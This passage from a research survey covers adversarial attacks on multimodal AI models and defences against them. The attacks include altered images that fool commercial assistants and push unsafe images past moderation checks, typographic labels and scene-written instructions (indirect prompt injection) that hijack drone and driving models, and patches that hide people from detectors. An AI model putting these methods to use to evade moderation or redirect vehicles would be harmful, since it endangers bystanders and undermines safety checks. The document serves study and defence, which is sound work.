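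Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images by hand through the three services' ordinary web pages and report an overall success rate of 92%, compared with an average of 79% in the main test without victim queries. The upload test shows that attacks can survive a service's own image processing, but it is a poor estimate of how often they do because the researchers selected the images.

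### Replications and newer models

O-Attack and VISTA are described in preprints by their designers, and no other group appears to have published a test of either yet. The older attacks have more independent support. M-Attack, for example, deceived several assistants in tests by Nie and colleagues and in separate tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. It succeeded on 29.1% of images against GPT-5.4 in the first test and 96% against GPT-5 in the second, but the models differ and the second test used a more lenient threshold. The two groups' results on Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ for FOA-Attack as well as M-Attack, with FOA-Attack succeeding on 50.2% of images in one test and 20% in the other.

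Other groups have had similar success with attacks based on the same principle. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no harder to attack. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports gains on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash even with less varied surrogates. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) extends targeted attacks to universal perturbations.

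Jia and colleagues likewise report that IAU-FOA did better than earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed assistants. Nie and colleagues also found that O-Attack deceived GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are newer than the GPT and Claude models in their main comparison. This suggests that updates had not removed the weakness.

### Getting past content moderation

If a company uses an assistant to screen uploaded images, a false description can let unsafe ones through. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. On unaltered unsafe images, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7%. After O-Attack, the rates fell to 9.1% and 1.0%. The models often supported a wrong verdict with a harmless description, such as people walking near a wall.

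Images made to elicit forbidden content from an assistant are a separate problem, and early studies found them hard to transfer between models.

### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent assistants can generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI suggested in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that this could serve as a defence. They let o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation for reasoning, without any adversarial training. Robustness improved across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attacks tended to zero, though they note "important exceptions".

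Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more inference-time computation also made smaller open language models more robust. However, it made them less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate reasoning.

A language model can reject a suspicious instruction by reasoning about it, but an image attack can corrupt the evidence before reasoning begins. If the image encoder's output consistently describes sheep, further reasoning is unlikely to reveal that the image shows a motorboat.

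*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this idea on the images from the 2023 Bard attack. Open assistants described the images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the images from the descriptions alone. When LLaVA-1.5, which has no adversarial training, wrote the descriptions, allowing Claude up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning did not improve robustness. OpenAI's o1, which received the images directly, was also far less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones.

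Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce O-Attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. Both figures are whole percentages, so the test may have used only 100 images, and the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. The result supports their conclusion that reasoning is not a reliable defence, but it is weak evidence that reasoning makes the attack more effective.

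Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more mixed. With extended thinking, the success rate fell from 64% to 60% for VISTA without victim queries and from 20% to 13% for FOA-Attack, and it barely changed for M-Attack. However, the average similarity between the model's answers under VISTA and the target fell more sharply, from 0.50 to 0.27. If the image pairs were comparable, reasoning may have made many false descriptions less similar to the target without bringing them below the lenient threshold of 0.3. A stricter threshold might then have shown a real benefit from reasoning on this model.

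### Visibility, compression and resizing

A budget of 16/255 allows each colour value to change by about 6% of its full range. The average change is smaller. Papers often report it as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values from 0 to 1 is

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(d)

where d is the root-mean-square change and the result is in decibels. A higher PSNR means a less distorted image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 30.2 decibels for VISTA, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8/255. By what seems to be the same measure, O-Attack's typical change is about 11/255.

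Both groups describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but neither reports testing whether people can see them. Changes of this size can show up as mottling in smooth areas such as sky or skin. O-Attack's perturbations also contain faint outlines of the target, which become clear when amplified. Someone comparing the image with the original would probably notice these changes, though a casual viewer may well miss them.

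Smaller perturbation budgets make the attacks harder to see but less effective. On six commercial assistants, O-Attack's average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The success rate of VISTA with victim queries fell to 26% on GPT-5 at 4/255. It did worse on the other two assistants, falling from 46% at 8/255 to 11% at 4/255 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 5% to 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Transfer attacks with changes this small are therefore still unreliable, even though white-box attacks at 4/255 can be highly effective.

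Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested whether ordinary image processing removes VISTA's perturbations, using 50 images and the threshold of 0.3.

| Processing | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90 | 96 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 92 | 92 |
| Resized to 512 by 512 pixels | 92 | 96 |
| Resized to 768 by 768 pixels | 90 | 94 |
| Gaussian noise | 68 | 68 |
| Median filter | 78 | 64 |
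| Averaging of neighbouring pixels | 62 | 56 |

JPEG compression and resizing made little difference. Each image accounts for two percentage points, so most of the changes in those rows could be due to chance. One likely reason for the small effect is that the attack places broad, coherent patterns over the main objects, while compression at these quality levels mainly removes fine detail.

Noise and smoothing helped more, but the attack still succeeded on over half of the images. These tests also favour the defender, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not adapt the attack to the processing. An attacker who expected smoothing could apply it at every step of the search to find a perturbation that survives it. Smoothing also removes details that an assistant needs to read small text or recognize distant objects, so applying it to every upload would reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

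## Written words in the scene as an attack

An attacker who cannot edit the image file may still be able to put a few readable words in front of the camera. Models trained on captions learn both to recognize objects and to read text, and when a written word contradicts the object, the model can answer according to the word instead of the object.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and suggested using this to attack it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) grew out of that suggestion and established the typographic attack, in which written text changes the predicted class. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note on it read "iPod", and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture. CLIP also classified a poodle as a piggy bank when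 several dollar signs were added to the image.

Vulnerability to misleading text is widespread among vision-language models, although OpenAI regarded it as a peculiarity of CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, reports that accuracy fell by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models on *SCAM*, a 2025 benchmark of real photographs with misleading text. Text added digitally had much the same effect as handwriting, so tests with digital text are a reasonable substitute for physical ones.

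This happens because CLIP's contrastive loss rewards any image feature that helps match the image to its caption. Web pictures often contain words that their captions repeat, such as the brand name on a box. An encoder that places the written word "iPod" near the caption "a photo of an iPod" matches more of these pairs correctly, and the loss does little to make it distinguish the word from the object. OpenAI similarly pointed to the abstraction of CLIP's neurons, which respond to a concept in both literal and symbolic form.

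Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the effect to particular parts of the image encoder. At every layer, they trained one simple classifier to predict the object and another to predict the written label. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word classifier was more than 99% accurate for every model tested. The jump came after a few attention heads that concentrate on text. These components gather information from selected image patches into the vector CLIP uses for classification.

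That vector is roughly a sum of contributions cⱼ from the heads and other components, so the gap G between the scores of the right caption a and the wrong caption b is about

G ≈ Σⱼ cⱼ · (a − b)

Heads that respond to the apple raise G, and heads that respond to the word "iPod" lower it. CLIP gives the wrong answer once the second group lowers G more than the first raises it. The formula leaves out a final rescaling and the influence of earlier layers on later ones.

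CLIP's encoder can still represent the object when CLIP gives the wrong answer. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) describes a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, each with a wrong category name printed on it. Adding captions that mentioned the writing, such as "an image of a dog with a word truck written on top of it", improved classification by 30% in one comparison and 58% in another. This has limited use as a defence because whoever writes the captions has to know the misleading word.

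### False labels and instructions

A false label written in a scene can change what a multimodal assistant reports seeing. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that use misleading text generated by the assistants themselves. These attacks reduced classification accuracy by up to 33%, and text generated by one model could also mislead others.

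An assistant can follow an instruction written in the scene even when it describes the scene correctly, because nothing in the basic design marks words from the picture as less authoritative than words from the user. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. Better object recognition would help against false labels, but it would not stop an assistant from following an instruction it has read correctly.

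### Signs that redirect drones and cars

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), tested signs on systems that use an assistant to control a vehicle. They chose three tasks:

- In emergency landing, a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker wants it to choose the crowded one.
- DriveLM, a driving system, asks an assistant a series of questions about six camera images and then selects an action. The attacker wants an unsafe action, such as driving on while pedestrians cross.
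- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, uses a detector to propose objects and an assistant to check which of them fits a description. The attacker wants it to accept a civilian car as a police car.

The assistants were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The attacker doesn't have their weights but knows the task and the system prompt, and can query the models beforehand. Simple signs did not always work, so Burbano and colleagues automated the search for better ones. A language model proposed texts and received feedback on the victim model's responses. An optimizer then tested combinations of text and sign appearance, scoring each on several images because an attacker can't predict the exact camera view.

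The table shows how often the answer matched the attacker's goal. "New images" are ones that the search had not used.

| Task | Assistant | No sign, new images (%) | Sign, images used in the search (%) | Sign, new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
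| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 33.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 | 15.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 |

Press accounts report 68.1% for landing and about 96% for tracking. Both figures match the paper's introduction, but its results table lists 72.8% and 92.0% for GPT-4o. The introduction's figures are probably from an earlier version. The press figure of 81.8% for driving matches the table.

The signs worked almost as well on new images with GPT-4o, but often less well with InternVL2.5. Burbano and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, assistants may become more vulnerable as their reading improves, though two models are too few to establish this. The InternVL2.5 result for driving is also weak evidence, because the model chose the attacker's action on a third of the new images without any sign, and the rates with and without a sign each have a reported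 spread of about 15 points.

In a closed-loop simulation, where the assistant's choices controlled the drone's flight, the drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign. With a sign on the other, debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs, according to press accounts.

Burbano and colleagues also printed signs and showed them to a small robot car. GPT-4o issued the attacker's command in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on another vehicle and 92.5% when it stood nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign.

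In one robot test, GPT-4o identified a possible collision if the car moved forward, but still directed it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. The sign therefore served partly as evidence about the scene. The drone tasks also depended on false claims about a roof or a car's identity, so "command hijacking" covers false labels as well as instructions.

These rates don't show how current assistants would respond, since both models are older than those in the 2026 transfer tests. The image sets also had only a little over a hundred pictures in total, and the drone pictures came from simulators.

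### How signs differ from altered pixels

An attacker who puts a sign in the scene needs no access to the image file or the victim model's gradients. Burbano and colleagues also optimized a sign with InternVL2.5's gradients, and it worked about as well as the signs they had found through queries.

They also optimized an ordinary adversarial patch for the landing task, with full access to the victim model, LLaVA-1.6. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% when it covered 64%. They did not test signs on LLaVA-1.6, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in success rate comes from the type of attack.

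Signs can still work when the distance and angle change, provided the camera can resolve the words. The drone images varied in altitude, distance and viewing angle. In simulated rain, signs succeeded on GPT-4o 72% of the time in landing and 80% in tracking. Optimizing over several views matters a great deal, because signs optimized for a single landing image succeeded 84.4% of the time on that image but only 48.4% on new ones.

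The main disadvantage for the attacker is that people can see the sign, understand it and remove it. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in examples from Burbano and colleagues, so an attacker could choose a language that few bystanders know. A sign on a rooftop may have no bystanders nearby. Printed patches against object detectors are also visible, but they contain no message that would reveal their purpose.

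### Blurring text or editing the encoder

The simplest defence is to find all the text in an image and blur it before the model processes the image. Hufe and colleagues compared this with their own method, *Dyslexify*, which switches off text-reading heads in the image encoder. It ranks the heads by the share of their attention that falls on text:

T = Σₓ [ attention to text patches in x / attention to all patches in x ]

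The method goes through the heads from highest score to lowest and switches off each one whose removal improves accuracy under attack, stopping before accuracy on ordinary images falls by one percentage point. This removed between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads without retraining.

The tests of both defences used OpenCLIP models, open reproductions of CLIP, and pictures from 100 ImageNet categories with a wrong label added digitally. A separate test measured how well the encoder could read by having it match pictures of words to a short list of candidates.

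| Encoder | Attacked, no defence (%) | Attacked, text blurred (%) | Attacked, heads off (%) | Reading before (%) | Reading with heads off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 80.8 | 78.6 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Blurring gave higher accuracy on every encoder and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. Combining the two defences brought almost no further gain. But blurring removes every word the text detector finds, whether harmful or useful, and the detector must run on every image. *Dyslexify* adds no work at inference time, but it roughly halved the smaller encoders' reading accuracy. Hufe and colleagues recommend it only where manipulation by text is a greater concern than the loss of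 reading. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier. On one dataset, added text reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and *Dyslexify* raised it back to 81.4%.

Other defences train on deliberately mislabelled scenes. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on synthetic typographic attacks, then averages the new weights with the original ones (*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, 2025). Defense-Prefix leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns a token to insert before the category name in each caption. Hufe and colleagues trained it on their mislabelled images and tested it on photographs of objects with handwritten notes. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 82.8% on one set of 180 photographs, but only from 54.4% to 62.2% on another of 1,000. Accuracy on unaltered pictures of aircraft fell by 3.4 points. Defense-Prefix doesn't change the image vectors, so the encoder can still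 recognise written words. For the same reason, it can't protect a LLaVA-type assistant, which uses CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified text-reading heads more accurately in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They split each head's output into features and looked at the images that activated each one. If those images had little in common except text, the head probably processed text. They also measured how much the text in an image contributed to each feature. Across five OpenCLIP models, suppressing the heads selected by this second measure raised average accuracy on the 1,000 photographs from 55.1% to 70.8%, compared with 66.1% for *Dyslexify*. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.4 points. The encoders also became worse at naming the written word, which is desirable under attack but a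 drawback when the task requires reading it.

A variant suppresses a head only when its output φ is unusually large for the image x:

( φ(x) − μ ) / σ > θ

Here μ and σ are the head's mean and standard deviation on images without text, and θ is a chosen threshold. With heads selected by the similarity of their images, this reduced the accuracy loss on ordinary images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but it also lowered accuracy under attack. The test responds to any text, so a genuine warning sign could trigger the same suppression as a false label.

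Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, arguing that typographic attacks are not differentiable and so cannot be optimized directly against the defence. But *CHAI* found effective signs without gradients. An attacker could run a similar search against an edited encoder or look for writing that a text detector misses. The accuracies above therefore measure performance against an attacker who does not know about the defence.

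Editing the encoder may also do little to protect assistants. *Dyslexify* stops the heads from writing to the single vector used in classification, but LLaVA-type assistants use the vectors of the individual patches, which can still encode the text. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Removing all text would be a serious loss for vehicles, because road workers often use signs to direct traffic. Burbano and colleagues also doubt that authentication would work in public, where a vehicle may need to follow directions from strangers. They argue that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, surroundings and mission, but they did not build or test such a defence.

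## Training multimodal assistants to resist attack

Most attempts to train assistants to resist attack start with the image encoder. A developer can put a robust version of CLIP's encoder into a finished assistant, or build a new assistant around an encoder trained on attacked images throughout its pretraining. The second approach has performed much better in white-box tests but requires more computation.

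### Swapping the encoder

To work in an already trained assistant, a replacement encoder such as FARE's has to give clean images nearly the same vectors as the original CLIP encoder did. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust-LLaVA* that this requirement allows only modest gains in robustness.

A recent attempt to improve on FARE fits their argument. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, add captions to FARE's loss. Their method, DAFT, minimizes

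L = max{ cos(v, w) − cos(v, c) + 0.2, 0 } + 0.5 ‖ v − v₀ ‖²

Here v is the new encoder's vector for the attacked image, and v₀ is the original encoder's vector for the clean one. The vector c represents the image's own caption, and w represents the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The first term is zero once the right caption leads by at least 0.2, and the second is FARE's distance. QT-AFT had already combined captions with FARE's distance in 2025, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues believe they are the first to use descriptive captions in this way.

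The DAFT and FARE encoders were both trained on COCO and put into LLaVA-1.5-7B. Under attack at 4/255, DAFT's average caption score was 32.7 and FARE's was 30.6. Their accuracy on questions was 24.5% and 23.6% respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On clean images, DAFT did slightly worse than FARE, and both scored about 20 points below the original encoder on captions.

An encoder swap depends heavily on keeping the new vectors close to the old ones. At 2/255, the caption score was 41.5 with both terms, 39.2 without the caption term and 30.1 without the distance term.

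### Testing an encoder before building on it

A developer who is willing to retrain the assistant doesn't have to preserve the old vectors, but does have to choose an encoder. Training an assistant around every candidate would be expensive, so *Robust-LLaVA* introduced a cheaper test. It learns a single matrix W that converts the vectors of a robust encoder r into those of CLIP's encoder c:

minimize over W the average of ‖ c(x) − W · r(x) ‖²

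Training updates only W, using ImageNet images. The robust encoder can then classify images zero-shot by comparing the converted vectors with CLIP's caption vectors. The tester attacks this combination with ten steps of PGD at 1/255 and measures the remaining accuracy. The test is a plausible guide because LLaVA also connects its encoder to the language model through a thin learned layer. If a matrix cannot recover CLIP-like meaning from the vectors, that layer may not recover it well either.

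Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet had less than 60% robust accuracy on every dataset. The two largest AdvXL encoders, whose adversarial training began with captioned web images, did much better. Three of the same researchers, Malik, Naseer and Khan, checked the prediction on more encoders in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, building a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B around each. AdvXLCLIP-L in the table is an AdvXL encoder trained without the final ImageNet stage, with the same design and size as LLaVA's usual encoder.

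| Encoder | Captions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, ensemble | Questions: clean (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 8/255, ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.34 | 9.58 | 5.06 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 14.04 | 12.48 | 0.00 |
| FARE | 87.56 | 55.00 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 30.93 | 25.92 | 14.19 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.33 | 36.55 | 20.32 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 26.12 | 19.08 | 10.12 |
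| AdvXL-G | 85.71 | 73.56 | 56.25 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 35.18 | 27.57 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.10 | 81.50 | 64.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 43.01 | 32.53 | 25.92 |

The caption columns show CIDEr scores averaged over two datasets, and the question columns show accuracy averaged over four. Only the ensemble attack uses several reference answers.

As the alignment test predicted, the encoder trained only on ImageNet made a poor assistant, and AdvXL-G made a fairly robust one. Under the ensemble attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy. It also did better on clean images.

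The gain seems to come from the encoder and not from adapting the language model to it. In another experiment, Malik, Naseer and Khan fully fine-tuned the language model with each encoder, including FARE. This raised FARE's clean score on COCO from 108.69 to 117.26, but raised its score under the ensemble attack only from 17.91 to 18.03.

Malik, Naseer and Khan conclude that adversarial pretraining on image-text pairs matters more than scale on images alone. Their comparison can't fully separate the two, because it includes no encoder with large-scale adversarial training on images without text. ViT-B/16 is smaller than the AdvXL encoders and saw far fewer images. Two AdvXL encoders of the same size, one trained with the final ImageNet stage and one without, allow a cleaner comparison. The encoder without that stage had higher average caption scores on clean images (100.0 to 82.9) and under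 the ensemble attack (44.2 to 32.9). It also correctly answered 42.3% of clean questions about writing in images, twice as many as the other encoder. Training for classification evidently removed information that an assistant needs.

Some developers combine several encoders to improve an assistant's vision, but including an ordinary encoder removes most of the protection against attack. With AdvXL-G alone, one assistant scored 110.40 on clean COCO images and 93.21 under a single-reference attack at 4/255. Adding the original CLIP encoder raised the clean score to 125.94 but cut the score under attack to 18.07.

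### A robust CLIP trained from scratch

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from DataComp-1B. Half of the captions came from the web and half from a captioning model. During training, they increased the image width from 112 pixels to 224 and then 336, and the number of attack steps from two to four.

At 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. The lead may come partly from ΔCLIP's larger image encoder, which has about twice as many parameters as theirs. However, unlike the other two, ΔCLIP had not trained on ImageNet.

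Wang, Xie and colleagues claim robustness at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance". This holds for ordinary ImageNet images, where ΔCLIP scored 74.8% and OpenAI's best model 76.6%. On the unaltered photographs of ImageNet Adversarial, however, ΔCLIP scored 46.1% and OpenAI's model 77.5%. Different training data could explain much of the gap, because an ordinary CLIP model trained on another web collection scored 46.5%.

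They then used ΔCLIP in a LLaVA assistant and trained the assistant on attacked images as well. They report that this model, Δ²LLaVA, was about 30% more robust than earlier work in captioning and about 20% more robust in question answering. When they attacked it with ordinary pixel perturbations, typographic attacks emerged even though the method wasn't designed to produce them. This suggests that written words may remain a weakness after training has made other small patterns less effective.

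### Adversarial training of the whole assistant

Adversarial training can also cover the whole assistant, using perturbations that raise the loss on its full answer. *Robust-LLaVA* had avoided this because of the computation it requires and the damage it does to visual reasoning. Malik, Naseer and Khan tried it with perturbations of up to 4/255 and three attack steps per example. They froze the image encoder and updated only the projection and the language model.

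With the original CLIP encoder, the assistant did worse after this training on both clean and attacked inputs. Its clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. At 4/255, even the weaker single-reference attack reduced the caption score to 3.3, compared with 9.6 before the training. Wang, Xie and colleagues got a similar result with an ordinary CLIP encoder and call it "a completely crashed model".

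A likely reason is that the frozen encoder's vectors for an attacked image describe the wrong scene. The language model can't recover the correct scene from those vectors, so training pushes it to rely less on the image and guess from the question. Malik, Naseer and Khan call a robust encoder a strict prerequisite, which goes somewhat beyond their experiment because they did not report adversarially training an assistant whose ordinary encoder could also change.

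The same training helped when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, the CIDEr caption score rose 1.9 points to 43.5, and question-answering accuracy rose 4.3 points to 30.2%. The accuracy gain is probably real because it appeared on all four question datasets, but the caption gain could be noise. Under the single-reference attack at 4/255, neither measure improved noticeably.

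With the robust encoder unfrozen during this stage, the caption score under the ensemble attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. A few steps of adversarial training on a small instruction dataset seem to undo some of what the encoder learned from web-scale pretraining. Extending adversarial training to the earlier stage, which aligns the encoder with the language model, brought almost no benefit.

Two other families of gradient attack gave results consistent with those of the main attack, which supports the scores measured under attack. However, the best assistant lost almost 40% of its clean accuracy on questions when the attack budget was 8/255, twice the budget used in training.

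### Random noise as a cheap defence

Adding random noise to each image before the encoder processes it requires no training. In tests by Malik, Naseer and Khan, Gaussian or uniform noise raised the scores of an assistant with the original CLIP encoder under the ensemble attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. Scores on clean images changed little.

They attribute this to the perturbation's fragility. Noise moved the vectors of attacked images much further than those of clean images, and mostly in a helpful direction, raising the average cosine similarity between attacked and clean vectors from 0.53 to 0.71. With their adversarially trained assistant, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so adding noise could improve it only slightly.

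The basic threat model assumes an attacker who has the assistant's weights but doesn't know that the operator adds noise. The paper's detailed results for different noise levels use this assumption, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who expects noise. In a harder test, the attacker averages the loss over several noisy copies of the image, and the paper reports that the defence still helped substantially. But it cautions that this result does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and according to its appendix, someone who knows the transformation could get around the defence.

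An adaptive test would have to be as thorough as the later attacks on diffusion purification, with enough noise draws and attack steps that adding more no longer lowers the score. It should also evaluate each attacked image on new noise draws and report results separately for one attempt and for repeated attempts. Until someone reports such a test, adding noise is a reasonable way to hinder attackers who don't expect it, but it is a poor substitute for a robust encoder.

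### The cost in clean ability and computation

On clean inputs, AdvXLCLIP-L scored only 4.2 points lower than the original CLIP in captioning and 2.7 points lower in question-answering accuracy. Adversarial training of the assistant lowered accuracy by another 2.4 points. It also lowered the captioning score by either 4.0 or 7.3 points. The size of this drop is unclear because the paper reports an average clean score of 92.1, but the scores it lists for the two datasets average 88.8.

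Robust assistants also mention absent objects more often. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in an image, the original assistant had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 86.4, compared with 84.8 for the adversarially trained one and 77.1 for FARE.

Encoders that are robust to small pixel changes have a more serious weakness in bad weather and poor visibility, which outdoor cameras regularly encounter. As simulated fog went from its mildest to its heaviest level, the caption score fell by 14% with the original CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE. Reduced contrast lowered the score by 31% with the original and by about 94% with both robust encoders. Under Gaussian noise, however, AdvXLCLIP-L lost slightly less than the original.

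Each attack step adds roughly one forward and one backward pass to every training step, so an attack with k steps multiplies the computation by about k + 1. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that adversarial training usually adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. DAFT avoids most of this extra computation by fine-tuning briefly, and its developers trained each model on two A100 processors. A developer can also download the AdvXL encoders but still has to train an assistant around them. If that training is adversarial too, every attack step has to run through the language model as well as the encoder.

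### From LLaVA to frontier systems

All these assistants are small by current standards. The main experiments use LLaVA-1.5 with a language model of 7 billion parameters and images 336 pixels wide. Malik, Naseer and Khan also tried AdvXLCLIP-L in OpenFlamingo-7B, which is about the same size, and it did better there than the original CLIP and FARE. Frontier systems have much larger language models, and their users expect them to read dense documents and notice small details. Adversarial training would multiply the cost of an already very expensive training run, and nobody has published a test showing that the gains carry over to these systems.

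A robust encoder might still help protect a commercial service against transfer attacks, because attackers usually compute them on ordinary CLIP models. Images computed at 8/255 against an assistant with the original CLIP lowered the COCO score of an assistant with AdvXL-G only from 110.40 to 109.75. An attacker who suspected a robust encoder could use another robust encoder as the surrogate. Images computed on AdvXL-H reduced the same assistant's score to 95.12, a modest loss for an attack with a single surrogate.

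In a test with five surrogate models and a perturbation budget of 16/255, assistants with AdvXLCLIP encoders identified the main object 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the next best robust model. The test used only 100 images, ordinary surrogates and an untargeted attack. No one has tested these encoders against the targeted attacks that deceived commercial assistants in 2026.

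## Open-vocabulary detectors and grounding models

An object detector identifies the objects in an image and draws a box around each one. A closed-set detector finds only the classes in its training labels, such as the 80 in COCO. An open-vocabulary detector, such as YOLO-World or Grounding DINO, finds the objects named in a text prompt. A grounding model is a multimodal assistant that returns box coordinates when asked to locate something. An adversarial patch worn on the body can hide a person from all three kinds of model, but it has to lower a different quantity in each.

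### What a patch has to suppress

A closed-set detector proposes many boxes, scores each one for every class, and reports those whose score passes a threshold. If zₖ is the person score of proposal k, the attacker looks for a patch that does this:

minimize maxₖ zₖ

The attack has to lower the highest score because a single surviving box is enough to reveal the person.

An open-vocabulary detector scores a region by comparing its vector rₖ with the vector t of the prompt, much as CLIP compares a whole image with a caption. The attacker lowers the best match:

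minimize maxₖ sim(rₖ, t)

Most grounding models give no confidence score with a box. They write it token by token, so the attacker lowers the probability of the token b that opens the box, given the image x and the prompt q:

minimize log P(b | x, q)

The attack's effect depends on the model's output format. PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3 start a box with a special token, so the attack can remove the box by suppressing that token. Qwen3-VL, MiniCPM-V and LFM2.5-VL write coordinates as ordinary text and usually produce some even under attack, so the attack can misplace the box but rarely remove it.

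### Patches against eleven models

*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) used these objectives to compare three closed-set detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five grounding models. The grounding models have at most 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a vehicle or robot.

For each model, they optimized one patch with full access to the weights, using 1,324 photographs that each show a single person. They pasted the square patch, half as wide as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, onto the middle of the person. During training they rotated it by up to 20 degrees and varied its brightness by up to 10%. Two small penalties favoured printable colours and smooth patterns. They then tested the patches on 331 other photographs from the same sources and on 999 street scenes from Waymo, a driverless-car company.

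Any patch hides part of the person, so a detector may fail without being deceived. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a plain grey square of the same size and counted only the images in which the model still found the person. They call the result the conditional attack success rate:

cASR = (found with the grey patch but not with the adversarial patch) / (found with the grey patch)

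A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.

The table gives the conditional success rate and divides it into three kinds of failure. All figures are percentages.

| Model | cASR, photographs | cASR, Waymo | No box, photographs | No box, Waymo | Box on patch, photographs | Box on patch, Waymo | Box elsewhere, photographs | Box elsewhere, Waymo |
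|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed-set* | | | | | | | | |
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 86.1 | 72.8 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 38.7 | 62.2 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 80.4 | 53.5 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 18.7 |
| *Open-vocabulary* | | | | | | | | |
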